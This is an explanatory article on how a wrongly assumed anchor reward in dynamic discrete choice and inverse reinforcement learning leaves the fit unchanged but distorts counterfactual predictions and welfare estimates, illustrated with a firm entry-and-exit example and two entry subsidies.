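# Wrongly assumed anchor rewards and their effect on counterfactual predictions and welfare

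## Inferring rewards from observed choices

People and firms consider future consequences in many decisions, such as when to replace a machine or whether to plant a field. Analysts can often observe the decisions and the circumstances around them, but rarely the costs and benefits behind them. In dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, and inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, analysts infer rewards that would make the decisions sensible. The decisions never fully determine the rewards, so analysts fix some of them in advance. Usually they pick one action, the anchor, and assume its reward in every situation, most often zero. If the assumed value is wrong, the estimated model fits the observed decisions just as well, but other rewards in it are wrong too, and so are some of the predictions based on them.

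Researchers usually infer rewards to answer a question about a situation that nobody has observed. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Engineers use inferred rewards for other purposes. Google Maps researchers, for example, inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and used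 the result to recommend routes.

### A firm that enters and leaves a market

A small example from Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, contains everything needed to see the problem. Each year a firm decides whether to be active in a market. Its *state* s has two parts: whether it was active last year (k = 1) or not (k = 0), and the level of demand w, which is high, medium or low. That makes six states. The firm has two *actions*, active and inactive, and the *reward* r(s,a) is what action a pays at once in state s. (Economists say "flow payoff" or "utility".)

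A firm that stays out of the market gets 0. A firm pays an entry cost when it enters and receives a scrap value when it leaves. While it stays active, it earns the year's profit on sales minus a fixed cost. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) gives the example of a hotel. The entry cost covers the land, the building, the permit and any franchise fee. The fixed cost covers leased equipment, property tax and upkeep. The scrap value is what the owner gets from selling the land, building and furniture, minus the cost of closing down.

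Kalouptsidi and colleagues set the entry cost at 9, the scrap value at 10 and the fixed cost at 5.5. Profit on sales is 13.5 when demand is high, 6 when it is medium and about 0.17 when it is low. The analyst can work out these profits separately, from data on prices and quantities. The last column below shows how the firm behaves under these rewards.

| Last year | Demand | Reward if inactive | Reward if active | Probability of being active |
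|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive (k = 0) | High | 0 | −9 | 93.61% |
| Inactive (k = 0) | Medium | 0 | −9 | 87.48% |
| Inactive (k = 0) | Low | 0 | −9 | 72.99% |
| Active (k = 1) | High | 10 | 8 | 99.99% |
| Active (k = 1) | Medium | 10 | 0.5 | 80.91% |
| Active (k = 1) | Low | 10 | −5.33 | 0.48% |

When demand is low, an outside firm enters almost three times in four, while a firm already inside nearly always leaves. A firm that enters for 9 can sell up a year later for 10, which is worth 9.5 today, so the sale covers the cost of entry even if the firm never makes an operating profit. Only a model in which the firm looks ahead can explain this behaviour.

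The *transition matrix* P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each next state when the firm takes action a. In the example, next year's k equals this year's action, and demand changes regardless of what the firm does. After a medium year, demand is high with probability 0.3, medium with 0.4 and low with 0.3. The *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm puts on next year's value, and is 0.95 in the example.

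The model described so far implies that all firms in the same state act alike, but real firms don't. Economists therefore add a private taste shock to the reward of each action each year, which the firm observes but the analyst doesn't. For example, a manager may have an unusually good offer for the building. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) sets out the usual assumptions. The shocks add to the rewards, average zero and are independent across periods, given the observed state and action. The decision maker also has correct beliefs about the transitions. The independence assumption is strong because it rules out a manager who is persistently better or worse than the data suggest.

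### Values and choice probabilities

Let V(s) be the value of being in state s: the expected discounted sum of present and future rewards, shocks included, when the firm behaves as well as it can from there on. The long-run value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) V(s′).

The firm takes the action for which Q plus the private shock is largest. To turn this into probabilities the analyst has to choose a distribution for the shocks, and almost everyone chooses the Gumbel (or type I extreme value) distribution, because it gives exact formulas. With independent Gumbel shocks of unit scale, the probability of action a in state s is

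p(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b).

This is the *logit* rule, known as softmax in machine learning. Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. Because the shock scale is set to 1, rewards are measured in units of that scale.

The same distribution settles the value of a state. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables of equal scale is again a Gumbel variable, and its mean, when the shocks average zero, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q values. So the value satisfies

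V(s) = log Σ_a exp( r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) V(s′) ).

This is the model's Bellman equation. The value today is a "soft" maximum, over the actions, of the reward now plus the discounted value tomorrow. The log-sum-exp exceeds the largest Q because the firm sees its shocks before choosing, but the gap is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Since β is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, which a computer can find by starting from any guess and substituting repeatedly.

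Taking logs of the logit rule gives an identity that does most of the work later:

V(s) = Q(s,a) − log p(a|s), for every action a.

An outside firm facing medium demand enters with probability 0.8748. Its value therefore exceeds the long-run value of entering by −log 0.8748 = 0.13, which is the value of its option to stay out.

### The same equations in machine learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning derives the same model without private shocks. The agent chooses the probabilities of its actions directly and receives, on top of its rewards, a bonus equal to the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ_a p(a|s) log p(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent therefore spreads its choices across actions, giving up some reward for the bonus. Solving for the best probabilities in a state gives the logit rule again, and the value attained is the log-sum-exp.

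Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves in general that if the entropy bonus has weight one and the Gumbel shocks have unit scale and mean zero, the same rewards and discount factor produce the same values, choice probabilities and distribution of observed histories in both models. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, call this a folk theorem and trace it to a 2015 paper by Ermon and colleagues. The two models still explain differently why behaviour looks random, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. But no record of states and actions can distinguish the models, and the conclusions about rewards below hold under either.

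### What the choices reveal

Suppose the analyst has as much data as anyone could want, and so knows every choice probability and every transition matrix exactly. Suppose also that β is known. (In practice analysts mostly assume it. By the account in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), Magnac and Thesmar showed that choices alone cannot separate the discount factor from the rewards.) The logit rule then runs backwards:

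log p(a|s) − log p(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

When the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the log ratio of two choice probabilities equals the difference in long-run value between the two actions. Economists call recovering value differences from choice probabilities the Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper. The inversion also works for other shock distributions, though the formula depends on the distribution. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) restates the general result that, under the standard assumptions, value differences and choice probabilities correspond one to one. For the outside firm at medium demand, log(0.8748/0.1252) is 1.94, so entering is worth 1.94 more than staying out.

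Observed choices don't reveal the levels of the long-run values, because adding 100 to the value of both actions in a state leaves their difference, and hence the choice, unchanged. Nor do they reveal how the difference of 1.94 divides between present and future. In the true model it consists of an immediate cost of 9 and a future gain of 10.94, but an immediate cost of 5 and a future gain of 6.94 would give the same number. Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain that no comparison can separate the two parts, because the immediate reward and the expected future value both depend on the same two things, the current state and the action.

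Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the analyst sets each reward equal to the logarithm of the choice probability, r(s,a) = log p(a|s). The probabilities in a state sum to one, so the log-sum-exp of these rewards is log 1 = 0, and V = 0 in every state solves the Bellman equation. The logit rule then returns exactly the probabilities that the analyst started from, so the model fits perfectly. With these rewards, however, the entry cost at medium demand is 0.13 instead of 9, and the firm's future value is zero whatever it does.

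With A actions and X states, there are AX unknown rewards. Each state supplies only A − 1 independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities sum to one, so the data provide (A − 1)X equations. That is X too few, or one for each state. The firm has 12 rewards and 6 observed probabilities, so it is 6 restrictions short. A longer record of the same kind of firm in the same kind of market would measure the 6 probabilities more precisely but would not add any equations.

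Rust had already shown that the rewards in these models are not identified in general, where *identified* means having the same value under every reward function that fits the data. Magnac and Thesmar showed that exactly one set of rewards for the remaining actions fits the choices once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the shock distribution, and present and future preferences for one reference action. Changing the assumed preferences for the reference action changes the rewards inferred for the other actions, but the new rewards fit the choices equally well.

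### The anchor

Their result suggests the standard remedy, in which the analyst chooses one action in each state, the *anchor action*, and assumes that its reward is known. Fixing this *anchor reward* adds one restriction per state, which is exactly how many are missing.

The rest is arithmetic. Write a = 0 for the anchor action and P_0 for its transition matrix. Substituting the definition of Q into the identity for V, for the anchor action, gives

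V(s) = r(s,0) − log p(0|s) + β Σ_s′ P_0(s,s′) V(s′).

Only V is unknown here, and it enters linearly, so the analyst solves X equations in X unknowns. In matrix form V = (I − βP_0)^(−1) (r_0 − log p_0), where r_0 and p_0 list the anchor's rewards and probabilities state by state. With V in hand, the identity gives the long-run value of every other action, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log p(a|s). Subtracting the discounted future value then leaves the reward:

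r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) V(s′).

In the firm example, the natural anchor is inactivity. Suppose the analyst knows its true rewards, 0 for a firm that was out and 10 for a firm that sells up. An inactive firm begins next year as an outsider whatever it was before, so the value of starting a year inside the market rather than outside equals the scrap value plus a log ratio of the two probabilities of being inactive. Starting from medium demand, this advantage averages 11.52 over next year's possible demand, or 10.94 after discounting. Entry is worth 1.94 more than staying out, so its immediate reward must be 1.94 − 10.94 = −9, the true entry cost.

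The calculation worked because the analyst put in the right scrap value, which did not come from the choice data. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found that most applied studies of entry and exit set the scrap value to zero, and that some set the fixed cost to zero instead. Setting the scrap value to zero makes inactivity an anchor with reward zero in all six states. Neither a zero scrap value nor a zero fixed cost is plausible for a hotel that owns its land.

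According to *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the anchor action is often to do nothing, keep the status quo or take an outside option, and it may differ from state to state. An analyst can also fix an average over actions instead of a single reward, for example by requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats this as part of the same family of restrictions. Some studies don't name an anchor. In his 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines, Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that the operating cost is zero at zero mileage. But Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any set of restrictions just sufficient to pin down the rewards amounts to stipulating the rewards of some reference action, so an analyst who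 uses such restrictions has implicitly chosen an anchor.

### Counterfactuals and welfare

A *counterfactual* is a prediction of behaviour or welfare after a specified change in rewards, options or environment, such as a government subsidy for part of the firm's entry cost or an increase in the volatility of demand. To compute it, the analyst changes the estimated rewards or the transition matrices, solves the Bellman equation again and calculates the new choice probabilities with the logit rule. The usual measure of *welfare* is the change in value, Ṽ(s) − V(s), where the tilde marks the changed situation. This difference is the firm's gain or loss in each state, in the same units as the rewards.

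Observed choice probabilities are enough to predict what firms will do as long as nothing changes. But these probabilities depend on both what a firm wants and the circumstances it faces, so they no longer apply after a subsidy or a shift in demand. Predicting choices after such a change requires the rewards, which are assumed to stay the same except for any part the change itself alters. Welfare calculations need the rewards even more directly, because choices alone don't measure how much better off anyone is.

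Researchers in the two literatures use the estimates for different purposes, which affects how they view the anchor. Kang and colleagues write that econometricians look for the exact reward function so that they can simulate interventions, such as sending a customer a coupon, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning look for a set of reward functions compatible with the data. They say an arbitrary anchor is justified when the aim is to find some reward that explains the behaviour. Rawat and Rust, who have counterfactuals in mind, call the assumption of a known anchor reward "far from innocuous". Both positions can be right, because some counterfactuals are the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices and others are not.

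## Why a wrong anchor reward still fits the choices exactly

Reward functions that fit the same choices can differ in only one way, and that difference determines whether a counterfactual depends on the anchor. A wrong anchor reward adds some amount Φ(s) to the value of each state, and the recovery procedure then changes the other rewards by just enough to leave behaviour unchanged.

### From the anchor to the other rewards

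The analyst first solves V = (I − βP_0)^(−1) (r_0 − log p_0) for the values, where r_0 is the assumed anchor reward. The analyst then adds log p(a|s) to get the long-run value of each action, and finally subtracts the discounted future value to get that action's reward. Only the first step uses r_0 directly.

Suppose the analyst assumes r_0(s) + δ(s) when the true anchor reward is r_0(s). The *anchor error* δ(s) is −10, for example, if the analyst puts in zero where the truth is 10. Let hats mark the results. The first step now gives

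V̂ = (I − βP_0)^(−1) (r_0 + δ − log p_0) = V + Φ, with Φ = (I − βP_0)^(−1) δ.

The vector Φ is the *potential*, a name from reinforcement learning. Writing the inverse as a series shows what it measures:

Φ = δ + βP_0δ + β²P_0²δ + …

Φ(s) is the expected discounted sum of the anchor errors that an agent would meet if it started in state s and took the anchor action forever. An error that recurs every year is added each year, while an error met only once is counted once. With β = 0.95, an error of 1 in every state therefore gives a potential of 20. This is the worst case, because Φ is at most 1/(1 − β) times the largest anchor error.

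In the second step the analyst adds log p(a|s) to V̂(s). The log probability comes from the data and is correct, so the long-run value of every action in state s is off by the same amount: Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). The third step gives

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) Φ(s′).

The reward of action a is off by the potential of the present state minus the discounted potential that the agent can expect next period. For the anchor action this works out at δ(s), as it should. For any other action, in matrix form,

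r̂_a − r_a = (I − βP_a)Φ = (I − βP_a)(I − βP_0)^(−1) δ.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues write the whole recovery as r_a = A_a r_0 + b_a, where A_a is the matrix product that multiplies δ above and, in the logit model, b_a = log p_a − A_a log p_0. Both A_a and b_a come directly from the data. An analyst can therefore calculate how any supposed anchor error would change the other rewards, but cannot tell whether the error exists.

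*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020), which brought anchor actions into inverse reinforcement learning, derives the same expression by starting from an error in Q. If the estimate of Q is wrong by an amount that depends only on the state, the reward computed from it is wrong by that amount minus the discounted expectation of its value next period, even if the analyst calculates every probability and expectation exactly.

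### The same choice probabilities

It remains to check that an agent with the recovered rewards would really behave as observed. Kang gives a short proof. Take V + Φ as a candidate for the value function and put it into the Bellman equation with the recovered rewards. For each action, the reward plus the discounted future value is

r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) Φ(s′) + β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) [V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

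What the error takes away from the reward of an action it gives back in that action's future value, so only Φ(s) is left over. The log-sum-exp of a list of numbers rises by Φ(s) when every number on the list does, so the right-hand side of the Bellman equation equals V(s) + Φ(s) and the candidate solves it. The equation has only one solution, so this is the value function. The logit rule then gives

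exp(Q(s,a) + Φ(s)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b) + Φ(s)) = p(a|s),

because the factor exp Φ(s) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator.

The proof holds for any distribution of the private shocks, not just the Gumbel, because an agent compares actions within a state, and raising all their values by the same amount doesn't change which is best. If the analyst puts no further restrictions on the rewards, every anchor therefore gives the same predicted probabilities and the same likelihood, whatever the sample size. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the likelihood function is flat in every direction that corresponds to a change of potential. Testing the model on fresh data from the same environment can't reveal a wrong anchor either, since every anchor gives the same predictions.

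Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, write that a zero anchor "cannot be refuted by data" without further restrictions, though it may still affect counterfactual predictions. They also show that the unrestricted model can reproduce any choice probabilities, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. It would fit people who never think ahead as well as people who do, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the model or the anchor.

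### A wrong scrap value and a wrong fixed cost

In the entry and exit example, suppose the analyst takes inactivity as the anchor and sets the scrap value to zero instead of 10. At every level of demand, the anchor error is then 0 for an outsider (k = 0) and −10 for an incumbent (k = 1), a firm that was active last year. A firm that stays inactive from now on is an outsider from next year, so the error applies once to an incumbent and never to an outsider. The potential is therefore Φ = (0, −10) for k = 0 and k = 1.

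An active firm starts next year as an incumbent, with a potential of −10, or −9.5 after discounting. The reward from entering is therefore off by 0 + 9.5 = 9.5, which changes it from −9 to +0.5. The reward from staying active is off by −10 + 9.5 = −0.5.

If the analyst instead sets the fixed cost to zero, the anchor is in effect inactivity for an outsider and activity for an incumbent. The outsider's anchor reward is still correct, but the incumbent's is 5.5 too high. An incumbent that follows this anchor stays active for ever, and the error recurs every year, so its potential is 5.5/(1 − 0.95) = 110, while an outsider's is 0. A firm that leaves moves to a potential of 0, so the scrap value is off by the full 110 and becomes 120. A firm that enters moves to a potential of 110, so the entry reward is off by −0.95 × 110 = −104.5 and becomes −113.5.

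Kalouptsidi and colleagues recovered the rewards under each assumption from the true choice probabilities and obtained exactly these figures:

| Reward | True | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving (scrap value) | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entering (minus the entry cost) | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Staying active, high demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Staying active, medium demand | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
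| Staying active, low demand | −5.33 | −5.83 | 0.17 |

The distortions make economic sense. An analyst who rules out the later sale, worth 9.5 at the time of entry, still has to explain why so many outsiders enter when demand is low. The estimated entry cost therefore falls by 9.5, to −0.5, as if somebody paid firms to enter. The negative sign matters a good deal for predictions about percentage subsidies. Active firms' estimated profit also falls by 0.5, which is a year's interest on the sale. An incumbent that stays for another year delays receiving 10, which costs it 0.5. If the analyst ignores that cost, staying looks slightly too attractive unless the estimated profit is 0.5 lower. The analyst would therefore report a fixed cost of 6 instead of 5.5.

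Setting the fixed cost to zero makes incumbents look 5.5 a year more profitable than they are. When demand is low, they seem to earn 0.17 instead of losing 5.33, yet more than 99% of them leave. Only a very large scrap value, the payment a firm receives on leaving, can explain that. The omission adds 110 to the scrap value, bringing it to 120. The extra 110 is the present value of the fixed costs a firm avoids by leaving, 5.5 a year for ever, starting now. Every outsider would enter to collect the 120 if the entry cost stayed the same, so the entry cost has to rise too, by 104.5, the present value of the fixed costs from next year onwards. These figures depend heavily on the discount factor. With β = 0.99 instead of 0.95, the same omission would add 550 to the scrap value.

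The three columns imply the same behaviour. In each, when demand is medium, entering is worth 1.94 more than staying out to a firm outside the market. That difference is −9 now plus 10.94 later in the true model, 0.5 now plus 1.44 later when the scrap value is assumed to be zero, and −113.5 now plus 115.44 later when the fixed cost is assumed to be zero.

A negative entry cost might alert a careful analyst, but only because the analyst knows something about business that isn't in the choice data. The estimate also isn't always negative. When the scrap value is assumed to be zero, the estimated entry cost equals the true entry cost minus β times the true scrap value. If the true scrap value were 5, the estimate would be 9 − 4.75 = 4.25, which would look plausible.

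Restrictions beyond the necessary minimum, such as requiring the entry cost to be the same at every level of demand, can sometimes expose a wrong anchor. That requirement doesn't expose it in the example, because the estimated entry cost is wrong by the same 9.5 at all three levels. It could if the true scrap value varied with demand, since the error in the entry cost would then generally vary too, and no single entry cost would fit. Such variation is realistic. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite earlier work on shipping, based on demolition prices, in which scrap values varied dramatically with the state of the market. Abbring and Daljord reach a similar conclusion about related restrictions that require the reward to be equal in two different situations. These restrictions limit what the model can fit, so data can sometimes reject a false one, but in other cases a false one fits perfectly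 well.

### No other reward functions fit

So far the argument has gone in one direction, from an anchor error to a set of rewards that fits. The converse also holds: any two reward functions that fit the same choices differ by a potential in just this way. Suppose r and r̂ both fit. The identity V(s) = Q(s,a) − log p(a|s) holds for each of them, with the same choice probabilities. Subtracting one from the other gives Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a) = V̂(s) − V(s) for every action. Call this common difference Φ(s). Taking away the discounted future values then leaves

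r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = Φ(s) − β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) Φ(s′).

Every potential Φ also corresponds to exactly one anchor error, δ = (I − βP_0)Φ. The possible anchor errors therefore give all the *observationally equivalent* rewards, those that imply the same choice probabilities in the observed environment. There is one free number for each state, and the choice data are short by the same number of equations.

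Magnac and Thesmar proved the result for decisions over two periods. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for agents who plan over an infinite horizon and receive an entropy bonus. In their version the analyst picks any function v of the state, and exactly one reward function then both reproduces the observed choices and has v as its value function:

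r(s,a) = log p(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) v(s′).

The analyst cannot use observed behaviour to choose v. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods assume that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This assumption makes v constant, and so treats the person being imitated as someone who ignores the future.

Later work extends the converse to richer settings. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allow the reward to depend on the next state as well. Reward can then also be moved between the possible next states without affecting the choices, as long as its expected value stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers very general state and action spaces,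 including continuous ones, with a finite number of periods. In that setting, rewards can also take any value in situations that never arise.

All these results hold the transition matrices, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks fixed. They also rely on randomness in behaviour. If agents always took the best action, their choices would show which action was best but not by how much, and many more reward functions would fit. As Cao and colleagues point out, even a constant reward would fit, because it makes every action optimal. In the logit model, the frequency of second-best choices measures the gaps between actions, which narrows the possibilities down to a single potential.

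### Reward shaping

The term "potential" comes from a different problem. People who train artificial agents often add extra rewards to guide learning, a practice known as *reward shaping*, and the additions can backfire. If a robot earns a bonus for each step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect bonuses for ever by walking to and fro. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which additions are safe. Their answer was that a designer can give every state a potential and reward each move by the change in it (discounted, when the agent discounts). This leaves the optimal behaviour as it was, and no other addition is sure to do so unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe.)

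Designers use potential-based shaping, which adds βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, to change rewards without changing behaviour. An analyst who assumes a wrong anchor reward accidentally adds the same term with the sign reversed, and behaviour stays the same for the same reason.

The robot's trick fails under potential-based shaping because the additions cancel along the way. Over a path that runs from s_0 to s_T in T periods, the error in the discounted sum of rewards is

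Φ(s_0) − β^T Φ(s_T),

and the potentials of all the states in between drop out. It follows that a wrong anchor can't affect the comparison between two plans that start in the same state and leave the agent in the same position at the end.

In the firm example, an outsider could enter this year and leave the next, or stay out in both years, and either way it ends up outside. Entering and leaving yields −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5 in the true model, 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 with a zero scrap value, and −113.5 + 0.95 × 120 = 0.5 with a zero fixed cost. Magnac and Thesmar proved that choices determine a comparison of this kind for every action, once the discount factor and the shock distribution are fixed. They call it the action's "current value", which is what the agent gains by taking the action now and the reference action next period, compared with taking the reference action both times, if it behaves optimally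 afterwards. The data therefore determine the total return from entering and leaving, but not how much of it the firm receives when it enters and how much when it leaves.

### Which reward differences survive

Analysts often say that only differences between rewards matter, so that setting one of them to zero costs nothing. Whether this is true depends on what the actions do to the future. A wrong anchor changes the estimated difference between action a and the anchor action in state s by

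β Σ_s′ [P_0(s,s′) − P_a(s,s′)] Φ(s′),

which is zero only if both actions lead to the same expected potential.

A model is static if agents ignore the future (β = 0) or if their actions don't affect the next state (P_a = P_0 for every action). In a static model, a wrong anchor reward always shifts the rewards of all actions in state s by the same δ(s). A researcher studying which yoghurt brand shoppers buy can therefore set the reward of buying nothing to zero and still measure the differences between brands correctly, as long as today's purchase doesn't affect tomorrow's. Abbring and Daljord trace the custom of fixing one reward in dynamic models partly to intuition from the static case, where choices depend only on differences in immediate reward.

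Reward differences between actions and between states also remain correct in a dynamic model if the anchor error is the same number c in every state. The potential is then c/(1 − β) everywhere, and the reward of every action is off by c. Values shift by c/(1 − β) in every state, which is 20c when β is 0.95. No one can detect such a constant from choices, and Cao and colleagues note that even observing the same agent in two suitably different environments would reveal the rewards only up to a constant.

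Matters are different when δ varies from state to state. Write δ_0 for the anchor error of an outsider and δ_1 for that of an incumbent. With inactivity as the anchor and β = 0.95, the firm's other two rewards are off by

entering: 1.95δ_0 − 0.95δ_1,
staying active: 0.95δ_0 + 0.05δ_1.

The weights in each line add up to one, so an error common to both states shifts each estimated reward by the same amount. An error in the scrap value alone shifts them by different amounts. For each unit by which the analyst understates the scrap value, the estimated reward is 0.95 too high for entering, 0.05 too low for staying active, and one unit too low for leaving.

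Not all variation does this kind of damage. Suppose the owner of an inactive firm can earn money elsewhere, and earns more when demand is high, regardless of whether the firm was active last year. If an analyst assumes these earnings are zero, the error depends only on demand. The firm can't influence demand, so the expected potential next year is the same whether it is active or not, and the estimated reward differences between actions are correct. Those differences are wrong when the anchor error depends on something that the agent's own actions change, as the scrap value depends on whether the firm was active. Geng and colleagues suggest staying out of a market as a natural anchor because it typically earns a firm nothing. This is reasonable for a firm that has never entered, but an incumbent becomes inactive by closing down, and there is little reason to think that closing down pays exactly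 zero.

### A constant error when the problem can end

Even a constant error can distort reward differences if one of the actions ends the decision problem, as when a firm closes for good or a worker retires. Analysts usually set the reward in the resulting *terminal state*, and hence its value, to zero. Abbring and Daljord mention a well-known model of industry dynamics in which active firms put the value of exit at zero. If the anchor reward is off by the same amount c in every ordinary state but the terminal reward stays at zero, δ isn't constant across all states, and the result that a constant error preserves reward differences no longer applies.

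A firm decides each year whether to carry on or close for good, again with β = 0.95. If carrying on is the anchor and the analyst overstates its reward by 1 a year, the potential is 20 for an open firm and 0 for a closed one, so the reward for closing is overstated by 20. If closing is the anchor and the analyst overstates its reward by 1, an open firm has a potential of 1, and the reward for carrying on is overstated by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The two errors must differ, because adding 1 to both rewards would change behaviour. A firm that stayed open would collect the extra 1 every year, while a firm that closed would collect it only once, so firms would stay open longer than they do in the data.

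A constant error in the anchor reward is harmless when the final date is fixed, but not when the agent's choices affect how soon the end comes. Cao and colleagues show that with a finite number of periods, the reward at the end determines the value at the last date but not at earlier dates, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise sets the potential to zero after the last period. If the anchor reward is off by c in each period through the last, the potential with n periods to go is c(1 + β + … + β^(n−1)). This depends on the date but not on the state, so every reward is again off by exactly c.

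## Predicted responses when rewards or options change

In the observed environment, a wrong anchor's errors in present rewards and in future values cancel. Under some changes in rewards or options, they still cancel whatever the anchor error, but other changes lead to wrong predictions, sometimes with the wrong sign. For now, the transition matrices, the discount factor and the shocks are held fixed.

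### Adding a known amount

Let g(s,a) be an amount that a policy adds to the reward of action a in state s, and suppose the analyst knows it without having to estimate anything. A flat grant to every entrant is an example. The true rewards become r + g. An analyst with a wrong anchor works with r̂ + g instead, where

r̂(s,a) + g(s,a) = r(s,a) + g(s,a) + Φ(s) − β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) Φ(s′).

After the change, the analyst's rewards differ from the true ones by the same potential as before. Reward functions that differ by a potential imply the same choices, so the predicted choices are correct under any anchor. The estimated welfare effect is also correct, because the analyst's values are off by Φ(s) both before and after the change, and this error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

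Another way to see this is to compare an agent who always takes action a with one who always takes the anchor action. The gap between the present values of their rewards is

(I − βP_a)^(−1) r_a − (I − βP_0)^(−1) r_0,

and an anchor error adds Φ to both terms. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this gap and the known additions are all the analyst needs from the rewards to predict the new choices. In the entry and exit example, the 104.5 that a zero fixed cost takes off the entry reward equals the present value of the extra profit it creates in later years. The present value of entering and staying for ever is therefore correct, although every reward in it is wrong.

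In *Another Look at the Identification of Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Aguirregabiria (2007; journal version 2010) proved that known additions to rewards lead to correct predictions in models with a finite horizon and two actions. The analyst needs to know the difference between the old and new rewards, measured in units of something observable such as earnings or output, but doesn't need to know either reward function. Many policies meet this condition, including a change in the pension penalty for retiring early, a wage tax and a sales tax. Aguirregabiria used the method to evaluate hypothetical pension reforms for male blue-collar workers in Sweden. Later authors extended the result to infinite horizons and more actions.

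A percentage change, such as a sales tax, causes no problem if the analyst observes the amount to which the percentage applies. In the entry and exit example, the analyst knows the profit on sales, so they can calculate that a 10% tax on it takes 1.35, 0.6 or 0.02, depending on demand. A 10% tax on profit after the fixed cost depends on that cost, which the analyst doesn't observe. At medium demand this tax should take 0.05, but an analyst who set the scrap value to zero would compute 0, and one who set the fixed cost to zero would compute 0.6.

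### Two entry subsidies

Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the same example to compare two entry subsidies. One pays each entrant 0.9, and the other covers 10% of the entry cost. The true entry cost is 9, so both subsidies reduce it to 8.1 and the real firm responds the same way to both. The researchers then computed the predictions of the two wrong models, one with a scrap value of zero and one with a fixed cost of zero.

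Both wrong models predicted the true response and the true welfare gain exactly in all six states for the flat subsidy, but neither did for the percentage subsidy. The table gives the probability of being active.

| Last year | Demand | No subsidy | Either subsidy, true response | 10% subsidy, scrap value set to 0 | 10% subsidy, fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | High | 93.61% | 94.95% | 93.53% | 99.87% |
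| Inactive | Medium | 87.48% | 90.27% | 87.31% | 99.84% |
| Inactive | Low | 72.99% | 80.33% | 72.53% | 99.81% |
| Active | High | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 90.59% |
| Active | Medium | 80.91% | 69.59% | 81.44% | 0.44% |
| Active | Low | 0.48% | 0.29% | 0.49% | 0.00% |

In the true response, the subsidy leads outsiders to enter more often. It also leads incumbents facing medium demand to leave more often, because coming back later is cheaper. If the scrap value is assumed to be zero, the model predicts slightly less entry and exit, so both effects have the wrong sign. If the fixed cost is assumed to be zero, the model predicts that almost every outsider enters and that almost every incumbent leaves the next year unless demand is high.

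The welfare effects, measured as the change in the firm's value, go wrong in the same way.

| Last year | Demand | Either subsidy, true gain | 10% subsidy, scrap value set to 0 | 10% subsidy, fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | High | 5.420 | −0.289 | 88.255 |
| Inactive | Medium | 5.445 | −0.290 | 88.829 |
| Inactive | Low | 5.539 | −0.295 | 89.756 |
| Active | High | 4.535 | −0.239 | 77.068 |
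| Active | Medium | 4.727 | −0.248 | 82.836 |
| Active | Low | 5.219 | −0.278 | 84.802 |

The model with a zero scrap value predicts that the subsidy hurts the firms it is meant to help, while the model with a zero fixed cost overstates the gain about sixteenfold.

### Simulating the wrong subsidy

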